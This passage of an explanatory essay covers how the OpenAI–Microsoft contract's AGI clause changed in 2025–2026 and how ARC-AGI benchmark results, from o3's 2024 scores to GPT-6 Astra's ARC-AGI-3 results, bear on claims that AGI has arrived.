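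That last objection is weaker than it looks. Companies can agree on a cutoff for a gradual process, just as the law sets an age of adulthood even though children mature gradually. The secrecy is a better complaint, because a panel can be independent only if someone other than the interested parties controls who sits on it and what they may consider, and outsiders could not check either.

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, the day it announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed since October, but it did not give the definition. The profit test is very unlikely to have survived October in its reported form. The restructuring had given all shareholders ordinary stock, which removed the limit on early investors' profits, so a test based on that limit would have needed a fixed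 sum or new wording.

### The agreement of April 2026

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. It listed greater predictability as one of the benefits.

| Microsoft's interest | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
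| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API (the service through which developers use its models) | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

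The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, as did the technology journalist Mary Jo Foley in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). They are very probably right about the money and the exclusivity. It is less certain that they are right about the research methods, because the companies did not say whether a finding of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to them before 2030.

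OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, at any rate, no longer depended on AGI when the company welcomed its customers to "the AGI era" that September.

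## OpenAI o3's ARC-AGI scores and later claims of AGI

In December 2024, the same month the profit test became public, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored up to 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year. Of the three claims Edwards covered, this one had the best evidence, because an outside organisation ran the test and published the scores.

### How the puzzles work

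The computer scientist François Chollet made the original 1,000 puzzles by hand. Each shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the largest shape in every pair might turn red while all the others vanish. Most people would see this within seconds without being told what to look for.

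Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who helped build a variant of the benchmark, described its assumptions in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, posted the day after the announcement. A solver should need little or no practice on such puzzles, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and spatial relations. It should be able to find each rule from one to four examples. Chollet also suggested that an intelligent system should use little computing power on a new task. Under those conditions, a high score is evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar tasks. By contrast, GPT-4's bar exam result, which Musk cited in court, could be due in large part to the amount of legal text in its training data.

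Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize competition in June 2024 and renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI. Mitchell thought the new name gave the impression that solving the puzzles amounted to AGI. Chollet has repeatedly denied that it does.

### The test of December 2024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 "semi-private" tasks, which the organisers keep off the internet but have to send to a company's servers to test its models. At the lower computing setting, o3 made six attempts at each task and scored 75.7 per cent. At the higher setting, it made 1,024 attempts and scored 87.5 per cent, using about 172 times as much computing power. As Mitchell understood the method, the most common answer counted as the model's.

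Almost all of the extra computing power went to repeated attempts, since 1,024 is about 171 times six. It roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3 per cent of tasks to 12.5 per cent.

The jump from GPT-4o's 5 per cent is far too large to be luck, but it is harder to say whether o3 had overtaken people. For a score p on 100 tasks, one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 3 percentage points at 87.5 per cent, so a rough 95 per cent range for o3 is 81 to 94 per cent. An earlier estimate of average human performance, about 85 per cent, falls inside that range, but it came from the easier training puzzles. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, but two people are too few to represent the public.

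Programs built specially for the puzzles had also improved quickly. The best score in the 2024 competition was about 55 per cent, and ARC Prize noted that combining many entries that used little computing power could reach 81 per cent on the private tasks. OpenAI's result stood out because o3 was a general model that could also write software and answer questions about chemistry.

### What the answers cost

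At the prices ARC Prize has used since December 2025, o3 cost $26 per task at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher. The organisers had paid people roughly $5 per task, so o3 cost about five times as much as a person at the lower setting and about 900 times as much at the higher.

ARC Prize estimated these figures by multiplying the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) by the retail price of a comparable model. Mitchell reported the original figure for the lower setting as $20 per task. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the rates for o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, and in December to those for o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. One row of its table still seems to use the March rate, with 111 million tokens priced at $66,772, or about $600 per million. At that rate the higher setting would have cost about $34,000 per task, nearly 7,000 times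 a person's fee, and even the lower run would have exceeded the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard.

The model's answers were the same throughout. Any cost quoted in December 2024 was provisional, and the "900 times" figure reliably shows only that the higher setting was extremely uneconomical.

### Chollet's and Mitchell's assessments

Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks and wrote in the same report that he did not think it was AGI. He pictures an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits best. This works badly when no stored program fits. He thought o3 could assemble new programs by searching through possible chains of written steps, probably using a second model to pick out promising ones.

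Chollet wrote that nobody could have got these results by applying more computing power to GPT-4, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. If he is right, o3 is evidence against the simplest reading of Altman's essay from three months earlier, that deep learning mainly needed more scale. But OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the talk of search was misguided and that o3 could be a single language model producing text in the usual way.

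Chollet had two reasons for denying that o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9 per cent of the public set at the higher setting. He also expected its score to fall below 30 per cent on the next version of the benchmark, where a smart person with no training would get more than 95 per cent. He said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

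Mitchell found the performance "quite amazing" but doubted that it showed abstraction. She compared o3 with a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played much worse, apparently because it had learned particular arrangements of pixels rather than the concept of a paddle. She wanted o3 tested for the same weakness with slight variations of each puzzle or with the same concept in a different setting. She also considered 100 tasks too few for strong conclusions.

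OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since Chollet published those puzzles for people building solvers and the semi-private ones are different. But it fits poorly with the assumption that a solver should need no practice. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training, so outsiders could not tell how much it had helped.

OpenAI never publicly released the version of o3 whose December test results made headlines. When it released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different version. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41 per cent on the same benchmark at its low setting and 53 per cent at medium.

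### The label "simulated reasoning"

The label "simulated reasoning" in Edwards' headline means that o3 produces something resembling a train of thought, but leaves open whether o3 actually reasons. A flight simulator only imitates flying, while a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. If reasoning is like flying, o3 only appeared to reason, but if it is like adding, a good enough simulation would be reasoning, done by unusual means.

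The ARC-AGI scores can't show which of these readings is right, since the label would fit a model that scored 5 per cent just as well as one that scored 100. Mitchell's proposed variations would be more informative, because a system that had learned only surface patterns should do poorly on them.

A machine that only simulated reasoning could still meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so the label does not imply a limit on what the models can do.

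### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, on 24 March 2025. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. The released version of o3 scored below 3 per cent. The winner of that year's competition reached 24 per cent, at $0.20 per task. Soon afterwards the startup Poetiq scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

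*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85 per cent on the private tasks, and the winner had scored 91.25 per cent. That same year, a model with only 76 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot, scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times the released o3's score, though on a different set of tasks. Such a small model is unlikely to be much use for anything else, which makes it harder to treat these scores as a measure of generality.

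ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must discover by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

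At the launch, ARC Prize put humans at 100 per cent and the best AI at 0.26 per cent. The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

OpenAI also objected to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew long enough. When OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its reasoning and had it summarise the early part of a long game, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

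ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when OpenAI released it that September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent for the standard setup and 99.9 per cent for the one that preserved the model's reasoning. Later models show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
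| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI has a good argument for the higher figure, because a person who forgot all her reasoning after every move would play badly too. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because that setup treats every company's model alike, and it believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions by writing itself good notes. The 99.9 per cent seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, provided that people compare it with scores from similar setups, which many did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard setup. The proper comparison was 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a large improvement in two months.

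Better software could also greatly improve older models' scores. In July, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write out the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan its moves. Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. Astra's result is more impressive because it needed only general memory features, but Sol, which OpenAI had not presented as the start of an era, could evidently also score close to 100.

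### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he said that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", and perhaps with this model. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that "AGI has arrived".

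AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Both also had products to sell; Huang's company makes the chips that train and run such models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing, who he said had "very smartly sidestepped" the meaning of intelligence in 1950 by proposing a test that people could run.

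The capabilities might justify the term AGI even if the speakers didn't define it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. That is a broad range of ability for one system, and much of it is beyond most people.

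Chollet's condition from 2024 also looks closer to being met. The original puzzles went unbeaten for about five years, but the ARC-AGI-3 games for little more than five months. According to Faisal, the next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. Most people find that hard too, which suggests that the organisers are running short of puzzles that are hard only for AI.

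Yet ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Astra's gains were also uneven. TNW reported that it scored 61 on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The AGI Society adds that a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow that September. Astra formalised and verified the proof, which is therefore poor evidence that Astra in particular is AGI.

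The charter defines AGI in terms of work, where the evidence is less favourable to OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model Brockman and Huang were discussing. One research organisation's tasks are a small part of the economy, and a model could fall short on them while outperforming people in many other jobs. But by OpenAI's own definition, its president's claim was probably premature. "AGI" is a defensible description of Astra in a looser sense, meaning a machine with broad ability that performs at or above the human level in much of what it does.
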